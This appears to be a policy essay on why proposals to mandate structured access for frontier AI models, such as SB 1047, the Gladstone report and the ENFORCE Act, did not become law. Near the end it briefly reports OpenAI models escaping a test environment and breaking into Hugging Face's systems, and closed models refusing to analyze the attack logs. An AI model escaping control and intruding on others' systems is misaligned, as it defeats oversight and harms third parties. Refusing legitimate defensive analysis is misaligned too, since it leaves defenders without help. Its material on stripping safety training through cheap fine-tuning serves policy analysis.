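# Why proposals to mandate structured access for frontier AI models failed to become law

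## What structured access is and what a legal mandate would require

Structured access means letting people use an AI model through a service its developer controls, without letting them download the model. With ChatGPT, for example, a user types a question, OpenAI's computers run the model, and the user receives only the answer. A developer can instead publish the model as a file that anyone may copy and run. From 2023 on, legislators, campaigners and government advisers proposed rules requiring structured access for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. None of those rules was law on 6 December 2026, and observers disagree about why.

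### Weights and the range of release

The main thing a developer keeps or gives away is the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that let a model process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets these numbers and costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, but copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the file can run the model and change it by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

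A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, and closed if the weights stay with the developer. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many such releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch. They can still repurpose it, because that takes only the weights.

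Developers have several options between secrecy and full publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts generative systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, except read what the developer announces | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | Use successive versions as the developer releases them | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
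| Hosted access | Enter requests on the developer's site or app | Midjourney |
| API access | Send requests from their own programs, and sometimes fine-tune on the developer's servers | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, study and alter the weights on their own computers | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, with the training data and code as well | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release is a timetable for making a model available. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and studied possible harms between the steps. Developers can lose control of the timetable. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Solaiman also warns that a developer who gives weights only to selected researchers cannot fully monitor whether they pass copies on.

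Because there are so many options, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy. It places what people usually call open-source release at the last two levels of the table. For a legislator, the boundary between API access and download matters most, because API access keeps the weights on the developer's computers while a download puts them on the user's.

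### Two requirements, and why published weights meet neither

Shevlane (2022) named and defined the practice in *Structured Access*. Under this definition, the developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how users interact with the AI system. These controls must prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and stop users from getting around them by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane compares this with laboratories that print DNA for customers but screen each order first.

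Use controls serve the first requirement. Some are built into the software, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedural. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or simply vet its customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis. Procedural controls are much easier to enforce on a hosted service, because users log in and the developer can see what they ask, cap the number of requests, close accounts and change the rules later.

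The second requirement exists because use controls are worth little if a user can take them out. So the developer withholds the weights and the training code, and guards its servers against theft. It also has to watch for distillation, the training of a new model on the old one's outputs, which Shevlane would hamper with quotas on queries. (Fine-tuning as such can continue. A developer can let customers fine-tune a model on its own servers and vet the changes.)

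If the developer publishes the weights, a person who has downloaded the model needs no account, and nobody sees what they ask it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) says that after release a host can monitor use, limit rates, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. The developer loses all of these powers over every downloaded copy. License terms still apply but are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the license prohibited it.

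The model's trained refusals also remain at first, but they depend on the weights, which the user can retrain. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing.

Shevlane doubts that a developer can avoid the problem by publishing selectively. The same know-how has good and bad applications, so a user who knows enough to use the technology also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the final piece of code, which produces text, because the output was often offensive. Users could get nothing from the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Publication is also permanent. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but does not affect copies that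 people have already saved.

Developers can partly protect a model against malicious fine-tuning by filtering dangerous material out of its training data, which leaves less for fine-tuning to restore. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though it may remove some useful abilities, and nobody yet knows how well such methods work against real attackers.

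GPT-2 did not qualify as structured access under Shevlane's test, because OpenAI temporarily held back the larger versions but put no controls on modification. GPT-3 did qualify, because OpenAI ran it on its own servers, approved the users, and classified uses as generally safe, forbidden, or subject to case-by-case review.

Structured access has drawbacks, and much of the later political fight was about them. Open weights let people keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt a model to a language that no large company serves. A hosted service also lets its owner decide who may use the model and for what. Solaiman considers this tension between concentrating power and limiting harm central to every release decision. Shevlane argues that publishing weights lets each user use the model freely but gives them no say over how anyone else uses it. On this view, the way to spread power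 is to put structured access under public rules, with governments setting standards for which capabilities developers offer, in what form and to whom.

### Four legal routes to a mandate

A structured-access mandate is a legal rule that prevents developers from publishing the weights of certain models, whether by an explicit ban or by other means. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, studied open weights in 2024. Its *Policy Approaches* lists export controls, licensing, compulsory staged release, government approval before release and prohibitions on wide distribution as options. Proposals since 2023 have taken four main routes, illustrated here with a hypothetical case.

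Suppose a company called Alder wants to publish the weights of a model it trained with 2 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a cost of $300 million excluding wages. The model refuses to help with attacks on power grids, but Alder's testers have found that a few hundred dollars' worth of fine-tuning removes the refusals, after which it gives precise instructions.

#### A ban above a threshold

The bluntest route is to prohibit publication. Jérémie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI recommended this for advanced models in a 2024 report, with jail as a possible penalty, according to The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*. Under a threshold of 10^26 operations, Alder would commit an offense by publishing its model, whatever its tests showed, but could still sell access through an API. If Alder had reached the same capability with half that much computing, it could publish freely, which is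 the usual complaint about such thresholds. NTIA observed that people already make child sexual abuse images with models well below the size it was considering.

#### A license before release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) describes a license to deploy a model widely, which a developer would get and keep by showing that it complies with set safety standards. The paper adds that a license for development may be a useful complement, because a model can be stolen or leaked before launch, and because developers use models internally and with small groups of testers well before then. In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework that would have put an independent oversight body in charge of licensing.

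*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats training, the release of weights and API access as separate steps that each need approval, as in aircraft certification. If the standard for releasing weights requires safeguards to survive fine-tuning, Alder fails it, while a hosted version of the same model might pass. A license therefore amounts to a structured-access mandate only when downloadable weights cannot meet its standards. Under more lenient standards, a regulator could license the release of Alder's weights.

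Export controls, which limit what technology may go to foreign countries or foreign nationals, fall under this route if they restrict publication itself. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control once the weights are published.

#### A duty to control every copy

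A law can also rule out publication without mentioning it. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or models with similar performance, and required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model until they could certify it as safe. Alder could not have certified its model, because the bill counted a hazardous capability even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

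The definition of a full shutdown covered all copies and derivative models on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Because the text says "a person" rather than "the developer", a cautious lawyer could read it as including copies on strangers' laptops. On that reading, Alder would be in breach from the first download, because it can switch off its own servers but not ten thousand downloaded copies. A duty to monitor every copy would also put Alder in breach from the first download.

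Small changes of wording decide whether this route is a mandate at all. The final text of the bill, as it stands in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), limits the shutdown to copies "controlled by a developer". With those words the clause stopped being an obstacle to publication. (The idea of a shutdown power has since returned in another form: a House bill of July 2026 would let the government itself shut down or restrict risky models, as reported by Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.)

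#### Liability for modified copies

Liability keeps publication legal but exposes the publisher to financial risk. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2024 version of SB 1047 described civil penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. Alder would face penalties of up to $30 million and then up to $90 million, plus damages to injured people. These remedies applied only after harm occurred or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

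The final text required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a covered model or its derivatives from causing a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage. A person who fine-tuned the model with less than $10 million worth of computing did not legally become its developer. So if a stranger spent $300 retraining Alder's model and used it to black out a region, Alder might well face the claim. The company would have defenses, such as that the same information was reasonably accessible to an ordinary person elsewhere.

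Besides imposing liability, the bill prohibited a developer from making a model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause such a harm. Alder would struggle to call the risk reasonable given the test results it had on file. A single bill can therefore combine several routes.

### What it means that no mandate became law

The proposals failed in the sense that, on 6 December 2026, no binding rule from any of the four routes was in force to prevent developers from publishing the weights of frontier models. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* accurately called the choice between an open and a closed release in the United States "fundamentally up to the developer".

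Transparency duties do not meet this test. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a 2025 bill would require developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control but, unlike SB 1047, would not require them to keep that ability. Alder could comply by answering no and then publish the model.

Temporary orders do not meet the standard for a legal mandate. The US government restricted access to some closed models in 2026 without a new statute, but the officials who issue such an order, or their successors, can drop it without asking a legislature.

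On 4 December 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described three serious federal proposals, all still bills or drafts. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. On 2 December, a software trade group was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

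Six explanations for the failure are in circulation. Their supporters would put them roughly like this:

- Companies that publish open-weight models, and the investors behind them, lobbied against mandates and won.
- The evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible, was too weak to justify restrictions, as NTIA found in 2024.
- No government can enforce a mandate once weights have spread across the internet, so legislators saw little point in passing one.
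- Restricting American open-weight models would have handed users and influence to Chinese developers.
- No AI catastrophe has yet served as a focusing event, the sudden and visible harm that moves a problem up the political agenda.
- Legislatures pass few of the bills before them on any subject, and these proposals met the usual fate.

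## Proposals from 2023 to 2025 and where each one stopped

Most of the proposals from 2023 to 2025 stopped well short of a vote. The seven that matter most are a letter from two senators, an outline for a licensing law, a research paper, a consultants' report, a think tank's model bill and two bills in Congress.

### The LLaMA leak and the licensing idea

In February 2023 Meta released the language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within days the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where anyone could download it. On 6 June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how this had happened.

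The senators argued that Meta should have expected the leak and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. As an example of the danger, they noted that LLaMA wrote a note asking for money while pretending to be someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to write. They also thought that, at least for now, a company can update and control a centralized model more effectively than an open one. Their nine questions included whether Meta had considered giving researchers an API, or a restricted environment on its own computers, instead of the weights, and whether it had any policy on when a model is too capable to make public.

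The senators' letter to Meta about the LLaMA leak came close to asking why the company had not used structured access, but it proposed no rule. The senators also conceded much of the case for openness, including that centralizing AI could entrench the big technology firms. Open-source developers still objected to the letter, and experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* called it a threat to the open-source community. Meta did not change course and published its next model, Llama 2, in July.

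In September the same two senators announced the licensing framework. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), a company would have needed a license to work on language models like GPT-4 or on "high risk" applications such as face recognition. License holders would have had to test models for potential harm before deployment and disclose later problems. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) also lists oversight audits and limits on AI exports to adversaries.

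None of these conditions rules out publishing weights, and the framework was too general to settle whether the tests had to cover fine-tuned versions. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready for Congress by the end of 2023. The framework never got beyond an outline.

In 2023, Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors recommended in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that developers and governments treat some future models as too risky to open-source, at least at first. They argued that openness in ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, because outsiders find flaws and maintainers fix them. They expected the balance to shift toward attackers as models improve, because an attacker with the weights learns more about possible exploits, and flaws in a model take a long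 time to find and are hard to fix.

Seger and her co-authors also argued that only regulation can enforce safety standards before a model's weights are released, because courts can impose liability only after a release, and a release is irreversible. They listed liability, licensing, fines and mandatory risk assessments as options, but declined to recommend a mix because the right one would depend on context. A legislator who agreed with them would therefore still have had to choose a threshold, a regulator and a penalty. Seger and her co-authors did not claim that any existing model was already too dangerous to publish, and they warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

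### A ban and a permit for weights

A much blunter proposal came from Gladstone AI, a four-person company hired as a consultant to the US government. In October 2022 a State Department bureau that deals with weapons proliferation requested bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and delivered 247 pages in February 2024.

The report recommended that Congress make it illegal to train models above a certain level of computing power, and require government permission to train and deploy models above a lower level. Its wording on weights was slightly weaker. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, it said that the authorities should "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail as a possible penalty. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote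 the report, told TIME that he and his colleagues had spent a lot of time looking for ways around such a measure. They were persuaded by how cheaply a user with the weights can remove a model's safeguards. Harris said that once a dangerous model is out, "all you can do is just take the damage."

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) leaves the ban out of its executive summary. The summary proposes a new regulatory agency with licensing powers, as well as criminal and civil liability, and mentions open-access models only as an especially easy way for AI to spread.

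The full report also contained sample thresholds, which were very low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses them in *On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024). The second of four tiers began at 10^23 operations, the third at 10^24 and the fourth at 10^25. The report treats a leak of weights from the third tier as irreversible and a possible danger to national security, so Mowshowitz assumes that nobody could publish weights at that level. Models in the fourth tier were considered too risky to develop for the time being. GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, falls into the fourth tier. So does Alder's hypothetical model from the previous section, at 20 times the threshold, so Alder would not have got as far as deciding how to release it.

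A commenter replied on behalf of the report's team that all these numbers were illustrations, since any fixed threshold would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. That seems right, because the report offered legislators no other numbers to start from.

The report had no official standing. Its first page has a notice that its recommendations do not reflect the views of the State Department or the US government, and the department did not respond to TIME's request for comment. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sympathized with the worry about open models but wondered whether a ban would just move the open-source community to Europe. The third author, Mark Beall, had by then left Gladstone to start a political fundraising committee that aimed to get AI safety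 legislation passed by the end of 2024.

The Center for AI Policy, a nonpartisan research group in Washington, had already drafted a model bill for a similar scheme. A model bill is a finished text that outsiders offer to legislators in the hope that one of them will introduce it. *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) describes the bill as corresponding to the part of the Gladstone plan on licensing and liability. Both the bill and the plan would have created a Frontier AI Systems Administration. The Center promoted the bill in April 2024 with the announcement *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in which its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that private companies lack the right incentives to deal with the risk themselves.

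Mowshowitz also read this bill section by section, in *RTFB* (thezvi). It initially exempted models trained with less than 10^24 operations. Above that threshold, developers would have had to register their training plans and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any of certain benchmarks, it would have counted as "high-concern" and they would have had to stop training. A high-concern model would have needed four separate permits for the hardware, the training run, possession of the weights and deployment.

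The permit for weights is the closest any legal text from these years came to an explicit structured-access mandate. An applicant's score would have depended partly on preventing theft and on limiting access to people who also held permits. A developer who posts the weights for anyone to download cannot limit access that way. The deployment criteria would have been just as hard for that developer to meet. They included plans to trace the system, to shut it down if necessary, and to keep later changes such as fine-tuning from making it more dangerous. By Mowshowitz's count, a model with open weights would get zero on five of the eight original criteria.

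The drafters evidently saw this problem, because they added a section on open-source models. It required the agency to consider fairly both the difficulty of withdrawing such a model and the benefits of transparent, collaborative development, and it forbade automatic decisions. The drafters also exempted open-source applicants from fees. Mowshowitz thought the section made no sense alongside the rest of the bill, since anyone who took the criteria seriously would have to refuse an open model. He is probably right about most cases, but under the bill's text, panels of three officials would have scored each application as a whole, so a friendly administration could have approved some open releases.

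Under the bill, a developer who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit could have faced 10 to 25 years in prison. Open-source release would have been no defense against civil claims, and the president could have had weights seized in an emergency. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint".

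The bill had no sponsor in Congress at its launch, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The Center for AI Policy tried again with a Responsible AI Act of 2025, also as model legislation.

### Export controls and trade with China

The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act*, or ENFORCE Act (U.S. Congress, 2024), got further than any of these proposals, though people disagreed about whether it applied to open weights. Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on 8 May 2024 with one other Republican and two Democrats. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security could already stop exports of the most advanced chips, but McCaul argued that it lacked clear authority over AI systems. The bill would have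 let the president require a Commerce license to export "covered" AI systems, and it defined AI systems to include their weights.

The interim definition set no computing threshold. It covered any system that performed well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, such as making it much easier to build biological weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. It also covered any system that someone "could foreseeably" modify to do so, even if the developer supplied it with safeguards. This describes Alder's model almost exactly. Commerce would have had a year to replace the definition with its own.

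An export license requirement can limit publication because posting a file on the open internet makes it available abroad, which counts as exporting it. If Commerce required a license for Alder's weights and refused to grant one, Alder could not legally post them. The ACLU (2024) and three other civil liberties and technology groups warned the committee the day before it voted that the bill would let Commerce "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems.

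Export rules exempt published software only if the publisher places no restrictions on redistributing it. Many developers release weights under licenses that forbid certain uses or allow only research, so the ACLU and its allies feared that the exemption would not cover these releases. They wanted Congress to instruct the bureau to extend the exemption to open AI systems. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supports the bill in its *Vision Into Action Senate AI Roadmap* (2024) on condition that Congress closes loopholes "from open publication of model weights".

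In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support*, McCaul said the bill was meant to control closed systems and would not affect open-source models.

The bill as introduced is not limited to closed systems. It also extends the licensing power to items "not subject to control" under the existing statute, which one could read as including published software. But the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) stresses that the bureau would have no duty to use the power. McCaul may well have been right about what Commerce would do with the power in 2024, but his assurance would not have bound a later administration.

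The ACLU letter also raised a First Amendment objection. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, and the bill covered whole AI systems, including any code in them. The signatories conceded that lawyers disagree about whether weights on their own count as speech. But if a court applied a stricter First Amendment test, the government would have to show that the risks were more than speculative and that the controls fit them closely.

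The committee approved the ENFORCE Act on 22 May 2024 by 43 votes to 3, two weeks after its introduction. FYI's *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act* (2024) lists no later action, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025. Between the vote and the bill's expiry, NTIA advised against restricting model weights at that time. The Commerce Department's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights.

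Hawley returned to the subject that same month, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. His Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act would have banned imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China. It was a trade bill that covered AI in general and had no separate rules for frontier models. Read literally, it could have made it illegal for Americans to download DeepSeek's weights. It could also have stopped American developers from publishing their own weights, since people in China could download them. The bill did not become law.

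### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Route | Treatment of open weights | Last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' letter to Meta (June 2023) | None | Asks whether Meta considered an API or restricted environment | Letter sent |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | License | Would depend on the license conditions | Published outline |
| *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) | Several options, none chosen | Some future models too risky to publish, at least at first | Research recommendation |
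| Gladstone AI report (March 2024) | Ban, with licensing and liability | Consider outlawing publication, possibly with jail terms | Report delivered to the State Department |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (April 2024) | License, with liability | Separate permit for weights; the agency must weigh the benefits of openness | Full text, no sponsor at launch |
| ENFORCE Act (May 2024) | License, through export controls | Includes weights; no exemption for published ones as introduced | Passed committee 43–3 |
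| Hawley's China bill (January 2025) | Trade ban | Could treat publication as an export to China | Introduced in the Senate |

Only the research paper, the Gladstone report and the Center's bill proposed to restrict publication as such. Of those three, only the Center's bill had full legal text. The other two complete texts, ENFORCE and Hawley's bill, were about foreign access, and would have limited publication at home as a side effect, if at all. ENFORCE was the only one of the seven to reach any vote, and the chairman who steered it through said that it would leave open models alone. (California's SB 1047, in its narrowed final form, did pass both houses of the state legislature before the governor vetoed it.)

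No ban on publishing model weights came to a vote in Congress, and almost nobody there wrote one into a bill. Explanations mostly have to account for that lack of drafting. It is hard to attribute the outcome to opponents defeating legislation, because these proposals produced only one federal vote, and the bill won it easily. Opponents may still have kept ENFORCE off the House floor or persuaded members that a ban was not worth drafting, but showing that would take evidence about those particular decisions.

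## The explanation from lobbying by open-weight developers and investors

People who blame lobbying argue that opponents of the proposals had more reason to organize than the public did. A rule against publishing weights would have cost a few companies and investment funds a lot of money. It would have somewhat lowered the risk of disaster for everybody, but no single person would have gained enough from that to hire a lobbyist. On this view, legislators heard mostly from the companies and funds because the public didn't organize.

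Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) makes this argument about AI regulation in general. The Center, a campaign finance nonprofit, counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. It compares the donors with oil and drug companies and concludes that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. However, the total includes money from Anthropic, which wants stricter rules than most of its rivals, and the donations were for an election two years after SB 1047 failed.

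SB 1047 is a better test of the explanation because it had a full text, organized campaigns on both sides, recorded votes and a written statement from the governor explaining his decision.

### How SB 1047 changed before it passed

When Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, its shutdown duty seemed to reach downloaded copies of a model. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied the duty only to models and derivatives (copies, altered or not) that the developer controlled. It put the same limit on the duty to report, within 72 hours, safety incidents involving derivatives.

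The bill also became narrower in other ways. The final version covered only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing to train. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) reproduces the official summaries of successive versions, which show several late changes. Developers would originally have had to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division. The final version dropped the division and required a signed statement to the state's Attorney General instead. Earlier versions banned a release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. The final version changed "can" to "will", and the model had to "materially" enable the harm. Another change went against the industry by moving the start of compulsory annual outside audits from 2028 to 2026.

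The amendments are good evidence that lobbying affected the bill, but not all of the lobbying came from the open-weight side. The limit on the shutdown duty addressed a complaint from open-weight developers. Anthropic, which sells only closed models, had asked in July 2024 for several of the other changes, including the removal of the Frontier Model Division. After Wiener made them, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

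Open-weight developers still had reason to worry about the final text. Its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm also covered derivatives, including those outside the developer's control. Developers would also have had to describe how they tested for the risks of later modifications. Alder, the hypothetical company whose model loses its refusals after cheap fine-tuning, would not have had to shut down copies that others had downloaded, but the Attorney General could have argued that Alder should never have published the model.

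(The definition of a derivative is muddled on this point. Read literally, it includes copies that someone fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million and leaves out cheaper ones, which looks like a drafting error. The Attorney General could still have argued that Alder's original model materially enabled the harm.)

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. About three quarters of those voting in each house supported it, so the campaign against the bill failed to win over the legislature. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Overriding a veto in California takes two thirds of all members in each house, which is 54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The bill had passed with enough votes in the Senate but six too few in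 the Assembly, and the legislature did not attempt an override.

If lobbying explains the outcome, then, it must have worked through the amendments or through the governor.

### What the campaigners claimed

The bill's official co-sponsors were advocacy groups, including Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. In Wiener's press release after the veto, the Action Fund's Nathan Calvin said that catastrophic threats from AI might appear quickly and called the veto an unnecessary gamble with public safety.

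Meta led the argument about open weights. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger the open-source models that start-ups and small businesses rely on, depend on standards that did not exist, and fragment regulation. The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, quotes his letter.

The claim about start-ups is partly right. The final text put no duties on a business that only used a Meta model or fine-tuned it for less than $10 million, so the bill could hurt a start-up only if Meta stopped publishing its models. Sherman's warning was therefore partly a prediction about a decision that Meta itself would make.

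Meta's objection about standards was stronger, because the bill required developers to consider guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body, was still writing. Developers also had to take "reasonable care", a familiar legal test, but nobody knew what a court would consider reasonable for a frontier model. Meta also objected to fragmentation, and was right that one state would be acting alone, although the bill would not apply where federal law overrode it.

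Opponents in the venture capital industry, including Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator, also warned that developers could go to jail. This had some basis in the early text, which required certification under penalty of perjury. But perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so a developer who made an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have committed it. The final version removed the possibility of jail for perjury and relied mainly on civil penalties, damages and court orders.

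OpenAI also opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). At the time it sold access to closed models, which it could already switch off, so a threat to open weights cannot have been its reason. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead of the states. Anthropic mildly favored the bill, so the companies' positions did not strictly follow from whether their models were open or closed.

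Some opponents had no model to sell and objected for their own reasons, though Meta's lobbyists may well have welcomed their support. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would harm open-source development and university research. Her independence is less clear, because she had just co-founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that gives its models away, joined Mozilla and Hugging Face in sending legislators a letter raising concerns. In Congress, the ACLU opposed the ENFORCE Act on free speech grounds, also in 2024.

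### The governor's reasons

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, and never mentioned open source, model weights or the shutdown duty. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the public might get a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system is used, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. He wanted a solution based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

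Newsom rejected some of the arguments the industry favored. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that it might well need to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom's arguments fit poorly with the idea that he was doing a favor for open-weight developers. A law that followed his first objection would cover smaller models, and many more open-weight models are small than large. His point about context is also hard to apply to open weights. Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, replies in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state can either make developers build systems safely or let them build unsafe ones and then restrict how people use them, and that it has no way to enforce such restrictions. They would be especially hard to enforce on a downloaded model, since nobody supervises the place where it runs.

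Still, a veto message is weak evidence about motives. Newsom may have given respectable reasons for a decision he made on other grounds, and he has not had to sign the broader law that his criticisms imply. The Los Angeles Times headlined its report *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Newsom also begins his message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor with that many companies in the state may worry about losing them even if no lobbyist contacts him. Such economic dependence also gives business power over policy, but records of meetings or donations would not show it.

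### The open letter of July 2026

Two years later, most of the technology industry joined in a public defense of open weights. The Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models after the release of one, Kimi K3. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to share a letter opposing such restrictions. The letter had 25 signatories that day, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Andreessen Horowitz (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed that weekend (The Next Web, *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*). By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

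The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), begins with the open-source software of the 1980s, which now supports most of the internet. It argues that open weights let a hospital or a start-up use a strong model without training one or paying frontier prices. It also argues that customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices for everyone.

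The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers cannot control a model after publishing it and modified copies are hard to trace. But they think a ban would be the wrong response, because defenders need models of similar strength if attackers use advanced AI, and because a few closed models would be single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. The signatories ask for public investment in computing and data, and oppose "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend distillation as a normal technique when used lawfully.

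They had a recent example to support their argument that openness helps defenders more than attackers. That month, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reports that commercial closed models refused to analyze the attack logs, so Hugging Face used open models on its own machines. The incident shows that the argument was more than a cover for commercial interests, though one case does not prove it correct.

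Axios observes that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, and every additional model creates demand for them. Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave rent out the computers that run the models, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host open ones. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise have to buy access from OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies such as Uber and Spotify are customers that want cheaper AI.

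Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, is skeptical of everyone involved. Nvidia's Huang has another reason to like open models, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to depend less on Nvidia's chips. An executive at Replit, which builds its coding service on other companies' models, told Forlini that Chinese models could push down prices.

OpenAI's and Google's signatures fit this pattern less well, because both companies mostly sell closed models and a ban on Chinese competitors should have helped them. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. This is plausible, but a weakness of explanations based on interests is that, with a little ingenuity, one can find an interest behind any position a company takes.

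### Anthropic's reply

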